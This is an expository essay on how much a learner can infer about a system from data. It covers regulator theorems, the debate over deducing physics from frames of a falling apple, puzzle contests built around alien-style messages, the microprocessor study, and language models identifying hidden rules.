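So far the learner has wanted to know how a system works. Often the goal is only to control the system, and a thermostat does this without any description of the house. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, nevertheless claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with its system, meaning the two share a structure. They concluded that a brain, insofar as it regulates well, must learn by forming models of its environment.

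Conant and Ashby prove that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the event in the system, r = h(s). The event s and the response r together determine an outcome, and they call a regulator optimal when the entropy of its outcomes is as low as possible. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Using one of these responses more often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets the same outcome whenever a given event occurs, and the simplest one always gives the same response to that event.

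However, a function can be constant. A closed lid keeps a box dry in any weather. Because the outcome never varies, its entropy is zero and the lid is an optimal regulator, even though it does the same thing in sun and rain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and credit it in part to a 2021 discussion by Wentworth. They do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. The entropy criterion is also odd, because a regulator that reliably produces the same disaster scores perfectly. Li and colleagues add that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

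Conant and Ashby considered regulation by error primitive, because a thermostat, for example, can respond only after the temperature has changed. They preferred regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, such as a cow that generates extra heat when its skin feels cold air, before its blood has cooled. Kennaway takes almost the opposite view. He accepts that a model can improve control, but he considers measuring the controlled variable the only necessity. He argues that a controller that only calculated its response from sensed disturbances would do nothing about those it failed to sense, and would not correct for errors in its model.

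Later repairs to the good regulator theorem have changed either its claim or its setting. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently and that imply it will stay within the desired conditions. Every good regulator, including the lid, then has a model, but only under some interpretation, and the model need not match the true environment. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats the system and its regulator as two interacting computer programs and proves probabilistic versions of the theorem.

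### Agents that cope with changed conditions

A stronger result requires the agent to succeed in more than one setting. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision, such as diagnosing a patient, which affects its payoff but not its environment. The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including every common cause of any two of them, and the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on variables, for example by fixing a value or swapping "on" and "off", possibly choosing at random between several such changes. The agent is told what the change was but cannot practise in the changed environment.

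*Regret* is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and the agent's own. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such environments, if an agent has zero regret under every change of this kind, its policy determines the exact causal graph and probabilities of all variables that influence the payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, one can recover an approximate model from the policy. Its errors are at most proportional to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

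The two lamps show how the method works. An agent can bet a dollar at even odds that Y will be lit, or decline. Someone forces Y dark with probability q and otherwise forces X lit. If X drives Y, then Y is lit with probability 0.9 × (1 − q), so the agent should stop betting once q exceeds 44%. If Y drives X, forcing X doesn't affect Y, and the agent should stop as soon as q exceeds zero. An observer can therefore tell which way the wire runs from the value of q at which the agent stops betting.

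The thermostat handles many disturbances without contradicting the theorem, because it acts repeatedly on the variable it senses, while the theorem covers a single decision that leaves the environment unchanged. The thermostat also can't handle every change. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would make a cold room colder.

An agent's policy comes from its training data and its inductive bias. The result therefore also applies to training. If the data are only a passive record of the two lamps, no training method can reliably produce an agent that handles changes to both. A method that always assumes X drives Y will succeed only when that is true. It may be enough to add readings of X from a period when someone is known to have altered Y. If X was lit more or less often during that period, Y drives X.

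The theorem requires an agent to perform well under a huge range of changes, but it does not require the agent to have trained on all of them. Under Eberhardt and colleagues' assumptions, 11 well-chosen experiments are enough to identify the causal graph of 1,024 variables. If the agent also had enough trials to estimate the probabilities, it could work out what to do under changes it had never encountered. The environment has to vary in ways that distinguish between the possible causal graphs.

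Richens and Everitt acknowledge that robustness to fewer changes would probably require only partial causal knowledge. They expect the theorem to extend to agents that affect their environment, but they have not proved this.

### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state in full. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and receives goals of up to n steps, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

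From the policy of any such agent, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of 51 steps, the possible error is about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.01 takes goals of about 5,600 steps. Rare events are harder to recover. With goals of 51 steps and P = 0.001, the possible error is nearly seven times P, so a capable agent may have learned almost nothing about such events.

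The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one might ask a robot to push a sticky door 50 times and to aim for it to open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. The robot commits to one goal by its first action, and its choice indicates which outcome is more likely. Varying the threshold of 30 until the choice changes gives an estimate of how often the door opens.

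For goals that depend only on the next state, the conclusion fails completely. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so its policy contains no information about them. The policy of an agent with a single long-term goal also contains limited information. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, a fixed rule that names one action per state contains at most 46 bits, too few to specify the transition probabilities accurately.

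Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment of that size. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The word "contain" in their title means less than it may seem to. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan, so even an enormous table of goals and actions would count as containing a world model. The theorem also doesn't show what an agent must know when part of the environment is hidden. A 2026 follow-up, *What Capable Agents Must Know*, examines robust decisions under uncertainty.

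Richens and colleagues also compare the two theorems and conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If two variables change together at each step, an agent that knows how likely each combination of values is after each action can plan perfectly for any goal. It needs to know which variable affects the other only when someone interferes with one of them.

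## The dispute over how much could be inferred from a falling apple

Writers on artificial intelligence have long argued about how few observations a powerful enough reasoner might need to discover the laws of physics. The argument goes back to *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a commentary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. He claimed that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. The theory might rank below Newton's mechanics, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". The machine might guess it from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

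A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. In the story, scientists in a cleverer world than ours receive a pattern of 4,194,304 bits from flickering stars, then another every ten years. By the third, they have roughly worked out the mechanics of the alien universe the patterns depict. Yudkowsky accepted that data limit what anyone can infer, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half the remaining probability. But he thought Einstein came nowhere near this limit, and that Solomonoff's ideal predictor was the right standard of comparison.

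### Evidence counted in bits

He gave the reasoning in two earlier essays. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, on Read the Sequences, uses a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations. A box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for one in four of the others, so each beep supplies two bits of evidence. If a combination sets off 14 such boxes, the odds are two to one that it is the winner. With 17 boxes, or 34 bits, the chance of error falls below 1%.

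*Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) applies this to physics. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, he said he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends this answer. He argues that picking the right theory out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the theorist calls it a hunch, so Einstein must have had enough evidence to single out his equations before he could write them down. Einstein is unlikely to have had only just enough, such as 29.5 bits for a theory that needed 29.3, so he probably had far more and was right to be confident.

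In the discussion of the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may have been lucky. A theorist whose evidence is ten bits short of what is needed to identify the correct theory has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it. Among a thousand such theorists, about one will guess correctly, and people will remember how confident that theorist was.

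Three uncompressed webcam frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contain about 66 million bits, while general relativity might take only a few thousand to write down. The frames could still contain too little information about gravity to identify the theory, just as the sleeping operator's notebook held four million bits of data but only one bit about the lamp.

### What the motion reveals

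*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a detailed reply by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, attacks a stronger claim than the one in the story. titotal takes Yudkowsky to claim that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would invent the equations while playing with mathematics. But titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations, and takes the phrase "dominant hypothesis" to imply deduction from evidence.

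titotal grants that the machine can decode the images and that the first few would teach it a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the shifting pattern on its skin suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that its speed can change. After that, each frame adds less, and the 21st adds little to the first 20.

Three frames give a single value for the acceleration. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second, each pixel covers a millimetre, and someone drops the apple at the first frame. The apple falls about 5 pixels between the first and second frames and about 16 between the second and third, so its speed increases by about 11 pixels per frame. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the machine needs a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. If it can locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel in an image 1,000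 pixels high, it can distinguish about 40,000 values of the acceleration, so the measurement carries at most about 15 bits.

A wiki summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a more modest claim, comparing the feat to a first human who sees an apple fall and at once realises that its acceleration is constant. Even detecting constant acceleration takes more than the "one or two frames" in the summary, unless the blur within each frame also reveals the apple's speed.

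Under Newton's law, gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the centre of the Earth. Over a one-metre fall, the acceleration increases by about three parts in ten million. The apple ends up about 50 nanometres lower than it would under constant gravity, which is one twenty-thousandth of a pixel. Over the first three frames, the difference is smaller than an atom. General relativity's corrections to Newton's account of the fall are about a billion times smaller than the change in acceleration.

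Constant gravity, an inverse-square law and general relativity therefore predict the same pixels. For a Bayesian reasoner, this means that

P(relativity | pixels) / P(Newton | pixels) = P(relativity) / P(Newton).

The apple's motion cannot make relativity more probable relative to Newton's theory. If relativity is a serious candidate after three frames, that is because of the probability it had before the first frame.

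### Reasons to doubt Newton

titotal also argues that falling apples would count against Newtonian gravity for someone who knew nothing about the Earth. Two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel and show no sign of attracting each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal's own figure is about a tenth of this because the calculation leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but no webcam could detect either distance. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

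Other explanations are simpler than Newton's, which requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The camera may be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground may pull on everything with a constant force, or objects may just accelerate unless something stops them. Defenders of the original claim reply that a superintelligence would not assume that the world ends at the edge of the image, and that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions because a force spreading out from a point weakens as it covers more area. These are good reasons to include Newton's law among the candidates, but three frames contain no evidence that gravity varies with distance.

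The spaceship example is awkward for titotal's argument, because Einstein started from the idea that an observer in a closed cabin cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Seeing two apples of different mass fall together might suggest that idea to a machine that already knew a lot of geometry, but it would not confirm the idea, since a constant force per unit of mass would produce the same fall.

The classic tests of general relativity involved much larger objects. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), the theory accounted for an unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. It also predicted that starlight passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests. A blade of grass cannot replace such measurements. As titotal points out, its shape also depends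 on its unknown density and the internal structures that hold it up.

### What else a picture contains

Defenders have three main replies. The first is that relativity may be simple for a mind fluent in geometry. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, gives its central equation as

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik,

where the left side describes the curvature of space and time and the right side describes matter and energy. Solving this equation takes far more computing than multiplying a mass by a constant, but Solomonoff's weights depend on the length of a program and not on how long it runs. On the other hand, the symbols stand for long definitions, which also have to be counted. Einstein had the laws of electromagnetism and special relativity to build on, and next to them general relativity was a natural extension. A machine that has seen only an apple has no such reason to prefer it. No one in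 this exchange calculated the length of either theory, so the size of relativity's handicap is unknown.

The second reply is that a real image records much more than motion. Shadows show the direction of the light, and a lens bends different colours by different amounts. Noise is evidence that light arrives in packets, because the random variation in a pixel grows with the square root of its brightness. A machine might infer electromagnetism from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from electromagnetism. But an ordinary camera records only three colour values per pixel, too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and titotal argues that the machine would not know what temperature is, which it needs to interpret the glow of hot objects. Physicists also relied on experiments with magnets and currents, which a picture of an apple does not contain.

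titotal's own example pictures were computer graphics, and the software behind them used neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. They show that something can look like an apple without obeying either theory. They do not refute a claim about a webcam pointed at a real apple, which may record optical effects that the software left out. One ingenious reply is that somebody made the graphics, so the machine could still ask which physical laws allow such people to exist. That is possible in principle, but it requires simulating entire universes.

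The third reply is that considering a hypothesis is weaker than believing it. This is true, but the claim becomes empty if giving a hypothesis any weight counts as considering it. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every computable theory, including relativity, before it sees the first frame. A physical machine has limited memory. If it kept only the billion most probable explanations of the frames, relativity would have to rank among them to be considered.

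### The rules that link laws to pixels

The laws of physics do not by themselves predict any pixels. A complete hypothesis also has to specify that there is a camera, how its lens and sensor work, that it is near the surface of a planet, and that an apple is in front of it. The statements that connect the laws to the image are *linking rules*, and they have to be inferred as well. The total length of a hypothesis and the data it explains is therefore

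laws + linking rules + details of the scene + whatever remains unexplained in the pixels.

One defender guessed that all of fundamental physics would fit into less than a kilobyte and that the linking rules would take about a megabyte, over a thousand times as much. The length of these rules hardly affects the choice between Newton and Einstein, since both need nearly the same ones. It matters when either theory competes with a hypothesis that describes the image directly, such as "a red disc moves down, 11 pixels per frame faster each time". A short graphics program that traces rays of light to a few simple shapes would be somewhat better. It can draw a shaded red ball above a green plane using only geometry, without any theory of matter or gravity.

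To beat such a program, the full physical theory must predict the remaining pixels enough better to save more than the extra megabyte. The defender also guessed that a few frames hold a couple of megabytes of data that ordinary methods cannot compress, which would leave little room for that saving. Some of that data is sensor noise, which no theory can predict. A predictor that penalizes complexity equally in the laws and in the rules linking them to the pixels may even select more complicated laws if they make those rules simpler.

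These sizes are guesses, and nobody has measured them, but they suggest why it would be so hard to infer a physical theory from three frames. A hypothesis has to include its linking rules only once, however much data it explains. With years of varied video, the same megabyte would help to predict the weather, the tides and the movements of the planets, and the physical theory could easily become the shortest explanation. Contests to decode unfamiliar files grew out of this debate and test the early stages of such an inference.

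### What data imply and what a reasoner can extract

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes an argument that does not depend on whether the frames contain enough information. The author distinguishes the *maximum inference*, everything that follows from the data, from what a reasoner can actually work out. A list of a few hundred cities and a map determine the shortest route through all of them, but checking every route would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A machine that avoids a long search must already have useful knowledge, such as an inductive bias, which has to come from earlier data or from a designer. The author concludes that a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is mathematically impossible and that training an AI system will always be slow.

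The distinction is sound, and the seed of a pseudorandom generator is a clear example. But the existence of hard problems does not show that discovering gravity is hard. The author admits this and accepts that the time needed might only be proportional to the amount of data.

A minimum number of steps is also a limit on computing and does not imply a need for more data. A fast machine could study the same three frames for a century. Critics mentioned AlphaZero, a program that received only the rules of chess or go and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. When one of them asked whether the machine could play millions of games to help it understand the frames, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* replied that this would count as a lot of processing. That is a fair answer about time, but it gives up the claim that the machine needs more data. AlphaZero's success does not transfer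 easily to the apple, however, because AlphaZero had the rules, so every game it played was a correct example. A machine that does not know the laws of physics can only simulate its guesses about them.

Another critic pointed out that human DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, so people's inborn biases may be fairly compact. The author answered that DNA produces a person only with the help of a living cell, which contains further information. Evolution also accumulated the knowledge in DNA over a vast number of lives. This supports the point that a bias has to be acquired somehow, but it leaves open how large a useful bias must be.

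The stronger claim, that an almost blank general learner is impossible, conflicts with Legg's small general predictor, which has very little built-in knowledge and works in theory, although it would be uselessly slow. The post's argument works as a warning about feasible machines, but it does not establish how much data or time a well-designed one would need.

### Models trained only on old texts

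Nobody can test a blank superintelligence, but people can train a model on old texts and see whether it finds a later theory. Mentat's *The Einstein test* attributes a proposal for such a test to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A model would learn only from texts written before 1905, receive the puzzling experimental results of that time, and try to arrive at special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, which leaves out gravity. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't" do this. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether an AI system can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs.

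The trials so far have been small. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, reports that a project called Machina Mirabilis limited a model to knowledge from the beginning of the twentieth century. The model failed to find relativity or quantum physics. This is weak evidence about larger systems, especially since far less text survives from that period than today's leading models train on. A success would also need careful checking, because a single misdated book or the questions themselves could reveal the answer. If a judge who knows relativity picks the best of 1,000 attempts, that choice supplies up to ten bits of information.

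General relativity would be a harder test than special relativity. Much of the mathematics of special relativity was in print before Einstein's paper, but the central equations of general relativity had no comparable predecessor. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, notes that Poincaré already had special relativity's altered time variable but called it "fictitious time", whereas Einstein took it to be time itself.

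Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to find general relativity by induction, or generalising from observed cases. Newton's theory was extremely accurate, and experiments had shown that gravity accelerates all bodies equally to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A machine that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. In Zahavy's view, discovery also requires *abduction*, the invention of a new explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he grants that language models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but denies that they can invent a cause that no text has described. He argues that Einstein did this by imagining what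 a falling person would feel.

Zahavy's account can be reconciled with Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein must have had plenty of evidence, because evidence for a theory need not take the form of an anomaly. Zahavy lists seven requirements that Einstein placed on his equations, including that they reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak and that gravitational energy itself produce gravity. These requirements rule out a huge number of candidate equations, and several of them summarize centuries of measurements. The shift in Mercury's orbit contributed comparatively little evidence. If a wrong theory were equally likely to give any shift between 0 and 100 arcseconds, its chance of coming within one arcsecond of the observed value would be about 1 in 50, so a match would provide less than six bits of evidence.

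The history also shows the gap between what can be inferred from data in principle and what people can feasibly infer. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law. The mistake delayed them by two years, although they already had the data they needed. Zahavy thinks a current language model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. His stronger conclusion, that language models are structurally incapable of finding such assumptions themselves, rests largely on one historical case and his account of how Einstein thought. A well-run test with old texts would be better evidence.

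Most recent results concern problems posed by someone else. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and in some cases exposed errors in the experts' solutions. The physicist Suvrat Raju told the outlet that current models still lack the scientific taste to choose a question worth investigating.

Proposing a theory can also be easier than finding evidence for it. Physicists have studied string theory and loop quantum gravity for decades as ways to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics, but no experiment has singled out either, according to Science 2.0. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed another approach after working extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reactions to his preprint were mixed, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible*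 (2026). His model reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies, so even a perfect recording of a falling apple could not distinguish it from general relativity.

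## Attempts to reverse-engineer simple systems from their behaviour

The dispute about the falling apple led to an experiment. In the summer of 2022, someone posted a binary file online, presented it as a message from aliens and gave readers two weeks to describe the process that had produced it, preferably as a short program. The readers were allowed to work together, and they found the process in two days.

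### A queue of numbers

The program behind the file keeps a queue of numbers that starts with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step it looks at the first two numbers, x and y. If both lie between −2 and 2, it removes them and adds three new ones to the end of the queue:

(x, y) → (xy + 1, x − y, y − x).

Otherwise it removes only x and adds x/2, which keeps the numbers from growing without limit. The file contains all 2,095 numbers that pass through the queue, at 64 bits each, or 134,080 bits, while the program takes fewer than 20 lines.

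Participants first drew the file as a picture with eight bytes in each row. Some columns hardly changed from row to row, which suggested that the file consisted of eight-byte units. Eight bytes is the size of a "double", a standard format for storing decimal numbers. When one participant tried this format, all the values fell between −4 and 4.2, and the first few were short decimals such as 1.3 and 2.1. Others noticed that many numbers were immediately followed by their negatives, as when x − y is followed by y − x. A plot of the ratios between numbers suggested that each number depended on others about 73% as far into the file. Finally, one participant saw that some numbers were exactly half of earlier ones, worked out the other formulas and wrote a program that reproduced the file bit for bit.

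The contest's author had expected the puzzle to be difficult because the distance between a number and its sources grows to more than 500 numbers by the end of the file. Afterwards the author thought it had been too easy, because the numbers were in a standard format and the file recorded the program's entire run. Scientists usually have only a few measurements from a much larger system.

With a complete and exact record, a handful of matches is enough to confirm a formula, because a wrong one has almost no chance of matching a 64-bit number exactly. The limit of 2 can't be confirmed this way, because the file shows only that the limit lies between the largest number that did not trigger halving and the smallest that did. Every limit in that gap produces the same file, so choosing 2 relies on a preference for round numbers.

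*Challenge*, a follow-up, asked readers to work out another program of similar length. The program used only whole numbers, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run on its author's laptop. The author wanted to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs, and would have been "shocked" if anyone had succeeded. By May 2024, nobody had posted a solution under it.

The long running time is itself an obstacle. The author estimated that a faster programming language would cut it a hundredfold, from ten minutes to six seconds. Testing a million candidate programs of this kind one after another would still take about 69 days. However, the lack of a solution is weak evidence that people can't solve the puzzle, because few may have tried. One commenter suspected that many readers had used up their effort and interest on the first contest.

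### Pictures in unfamiliar formats

Another file from the same debate tested a prediction that the shortest program for reproducing a sensor's data would contain a model of the scene, a method for drawing it and a table of corrections. A sceptic made the file, which was more than a megabyte long and imitated the raw output of an alien camera. The bits came in groups of seven, and the last bit in each group only served to detect transmission errors. Four groups made up a pixel, and each pixel recorded a single colour.

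A solver found the picture before understanding the format. The solver had divided the bits wrongly and skipped most of them, but could still make out a grey image, which turned out to be a photograph of a bismuth crystal. The sceptic conceded that the hard part was over once someone could see the image. The solver then worked out the format and found that the sceptic had generated the noise by adding a random whole number from 0 to 1,676 to each pixel's value.

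The prediction about compression did not come true. Storing the noise takes at least 465,255 bytes, and the solver could compress the rest to 276,554 bytes at best, using a general-purpose compression program. The resulting program would have described the file format but contained nothing about the crystal as a solid object. The solver thought a three-dimensional model might save space with dozens or hundreds of photographs of the same crystal, but not with one. This agrees with the earlier estimate that a few frames of an apple are too little data for a physical theory to be their shortest description. The noise was artificial, though, and the photograph came from the web, so the exact figures don't apply to real cameras.

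The astrophysicist René Heller tested a much larger group of people, as he reports in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018). In April 2016 he posted a message from imaginary extraterrestrials, made up of 1,902,341 binary digits, on Twitter and Facebook and asked six questions about the senders, such as how tall they were. The first solutions arrived the next day. By the deadline in early June, 66 individuals and teams had answered correctly.

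The length of the message is the product of three prime numbers, 7, 359 and 757. If the digits form a picture with equal rows, only six widths are possible, apart from a single row or column. A width of 359 produces seven pages, one above the other. The first shows a frame, the second has the numbers from 0 to 756 in binary, the third lists prime numbers, and the other four contain images with two numbers above each.

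On the fourth page, the first of these numbers is about 1.6368 × 10³⁴ and stands for the wavelength of the signal, which participants knew to be 66.3 centimetres. The corresponding number above the picture of an alien is 6.048 × 10³⁴, which is 3.695 times as large, so the alien is 2.45 metres tall. Heller had based his unit of length on constants of nature, and some participants noticed that it differed from the usual one by a factor of about 2.5. They could ignore the difference because the known wavelength fixed the scale.

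Heller estimates that only about half of the correct answers were fully independent. He had given three hints on request, including the prime factors, and someone posted a solution online on 7 May. Most submissions after that were correct, compared with only a few before. He also concedes that his questions may have steered people's interpretations. He notes that receivers in earlier tests usually shared the sender's culture and education, whereas most people his message could reach had a very different education from his. But most of those who solved it lived in Western Europe or on the east coast of North America.

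Even sharing a profession with the sender may not be enough to decode a message. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake sent a similar message to nine colleagues who had attended a conference on alien life with him. The only reply was another string of digits, which formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass. The colleague who sent it had recognised that Drake's digits encoded an image, but the first correct solution came about a year later from an electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers.

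### A chip with nothing hidden

The puzzle solvers had only a system's output. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) examines a system in which researchers can observe every part. The system is the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers and game consoles. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 main transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of each transistor and the voltage on every wire. The simulator produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per simulated second.

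Jonas and Kording ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten simulated seconds each and applied the standard methods of brain research.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | several types with different roles | all these transistors are physically of one type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | they do general jobs such as adding |
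| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | a few strong relationships | these transistors do not directly control brightness |
| Correlate the activity of 64 transistors | weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | the interactions are simple |
| Average the activity in each region | rhythms similar to those in brains | the rhythms are by-products of the computation |
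| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | some real influences between parts | it missed others, such as one from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarise all activity in six combined signals | signals that follow the chip's clock and its switches between reading and writing | both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information |

In the second method, a true intervention, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all the games from doing so. A naive researcher might call one of the 186 that stopped only one game a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it would be a small part of a circuit that many programs use, and the result probably wouldn't carry over to a fourth game. Knowing that a behaviour depends on a part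 isn't enough to know what the part does.

The wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, so it was already a valid model for prediction and even for interventions. But Jonas and Kording wanted the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that adds or subtracts them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which their study partly inspired, makes this demand explicit by defining reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and economical. A list of the chip's 3,510 transistors does not meet this definition because, although faithful, it is far from economical.

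The data were extensive and detailed but, like the notebook of the lamp box, covered few conditions. The simulator ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, and the recordings mostly show them starting up. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the recordings therefore missed many aspects of the chip's computation.

The methods also could not propose the right kind of explanation. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. Without such a theory, one could treat the chip as an ordinary finite-state machine, but its main registers hold about 56 bits. That allows about 7 × 10¹⁶ states, and the upper bound on the number of membership queries for Angluin's algorithm would exceed 10³³. Assuming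 that the state consists of a few registers, each with its own role, makes the problem manageable.

Brains and chips are very different kinds of computer, so methods developed for one may not suit the other. Jonas and Kording accept this difference and the need for care in generalising, but they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small, free of random noise and fully accessible. Their argument is persuasive as support for the claim that large data sets are not enough on their own. It is less persuasive as a judgement on any particular method, since a technique that suits nerve cells might fail on transistors for reasons unrelated to its value in biology.

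*Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, cites the study to argue that researchers should first break down what an animal does into component processes, and only then look for the circuits responsible. Its biological example is a roundworm whose genome, cell types and complete wiring are known, although scientists still don't fully understand how the wiring produces its behaviour. This advice is hard to apply to the chip, because a careful analysis of Donkey Kong would mostly reveal the program on the game's cartridge, and the same processor can run any other program.

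### Language models with black boxes

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, gave language models three kinds of hidden systems to identify. The first kind consisted of 100 short programs that transform lists of numbers. The second consisted of 46 formal languages, which are rules for allowed strings of letters, such as "some number of As followed by equally many Bs". The third was an equation from economics,

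U = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + …)^(1/r),

which gives the value U of a basket containing amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of different goods. The model had to find the weights a₁, a₂ and so on and the exponent r, but could see only which of two baskets had the higher value.

In the main test, Geng and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Bayesian program the same randomly chosen observations, between 2 and 100 of them. With few observations, GPT-4o did better than the Bayesian program on lists and languages, perhaps because of its prior knowledge. But GPT-4o's performance levelled off at about 10 observations while the Bayesian program kept improving, so the later observations contained information that GPT-4o failed to use.

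The researchers gave the Bayesian program a hypothesis class that contained the true rule, while GPT-4o had to come up with its own candidates, so the gap between them does not measure reasoning ability alone. In addition, another version of GPT-4o graded the answers for lists and languages, partly on simplicity.

GPT-4o did better when it could choose up to 50 queries itself after seeing 10 random observations. In one language, every string had equal numbers of As and Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first assumed that these numbers could vary independently. It then proposed strings such as ABCCCC, learned that the system could not produce them, and corrected its rule. Random observations would not have included this evidence, because they contained only allowed strings, which always fit the rule "anything is allowed".

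Better data explain only part of the improvement. When Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a finished record of the same queries and answers, without the reasoning behind them, it did worse than when it had made the queries itself. Another model, Llama 3.3, gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's queries but more from its own. The Bayesian program did not consistently benefit from GPT-4o's queries either. GPT-4o's queries seem to have been useful mainly for testing the particular guesses it had made.

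The researchers also examined 20 failures for each kind of system. In 17 of the program failures, GPT-4o read too much into the data and proposed a needlessly complex rule (overcomplication). In 16 of the equation failures, it ignored observations or settled for a vague conclusion (overlooking). Kendall and Oprea's human participants also missed rules that they had enough data to identify.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have become much better at a related task. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests for AI systems, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. An AI system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a baseline from people who were new to the game. For each completed level, the score is the square of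 the ratio between the two:

(human actions / AI actions)².

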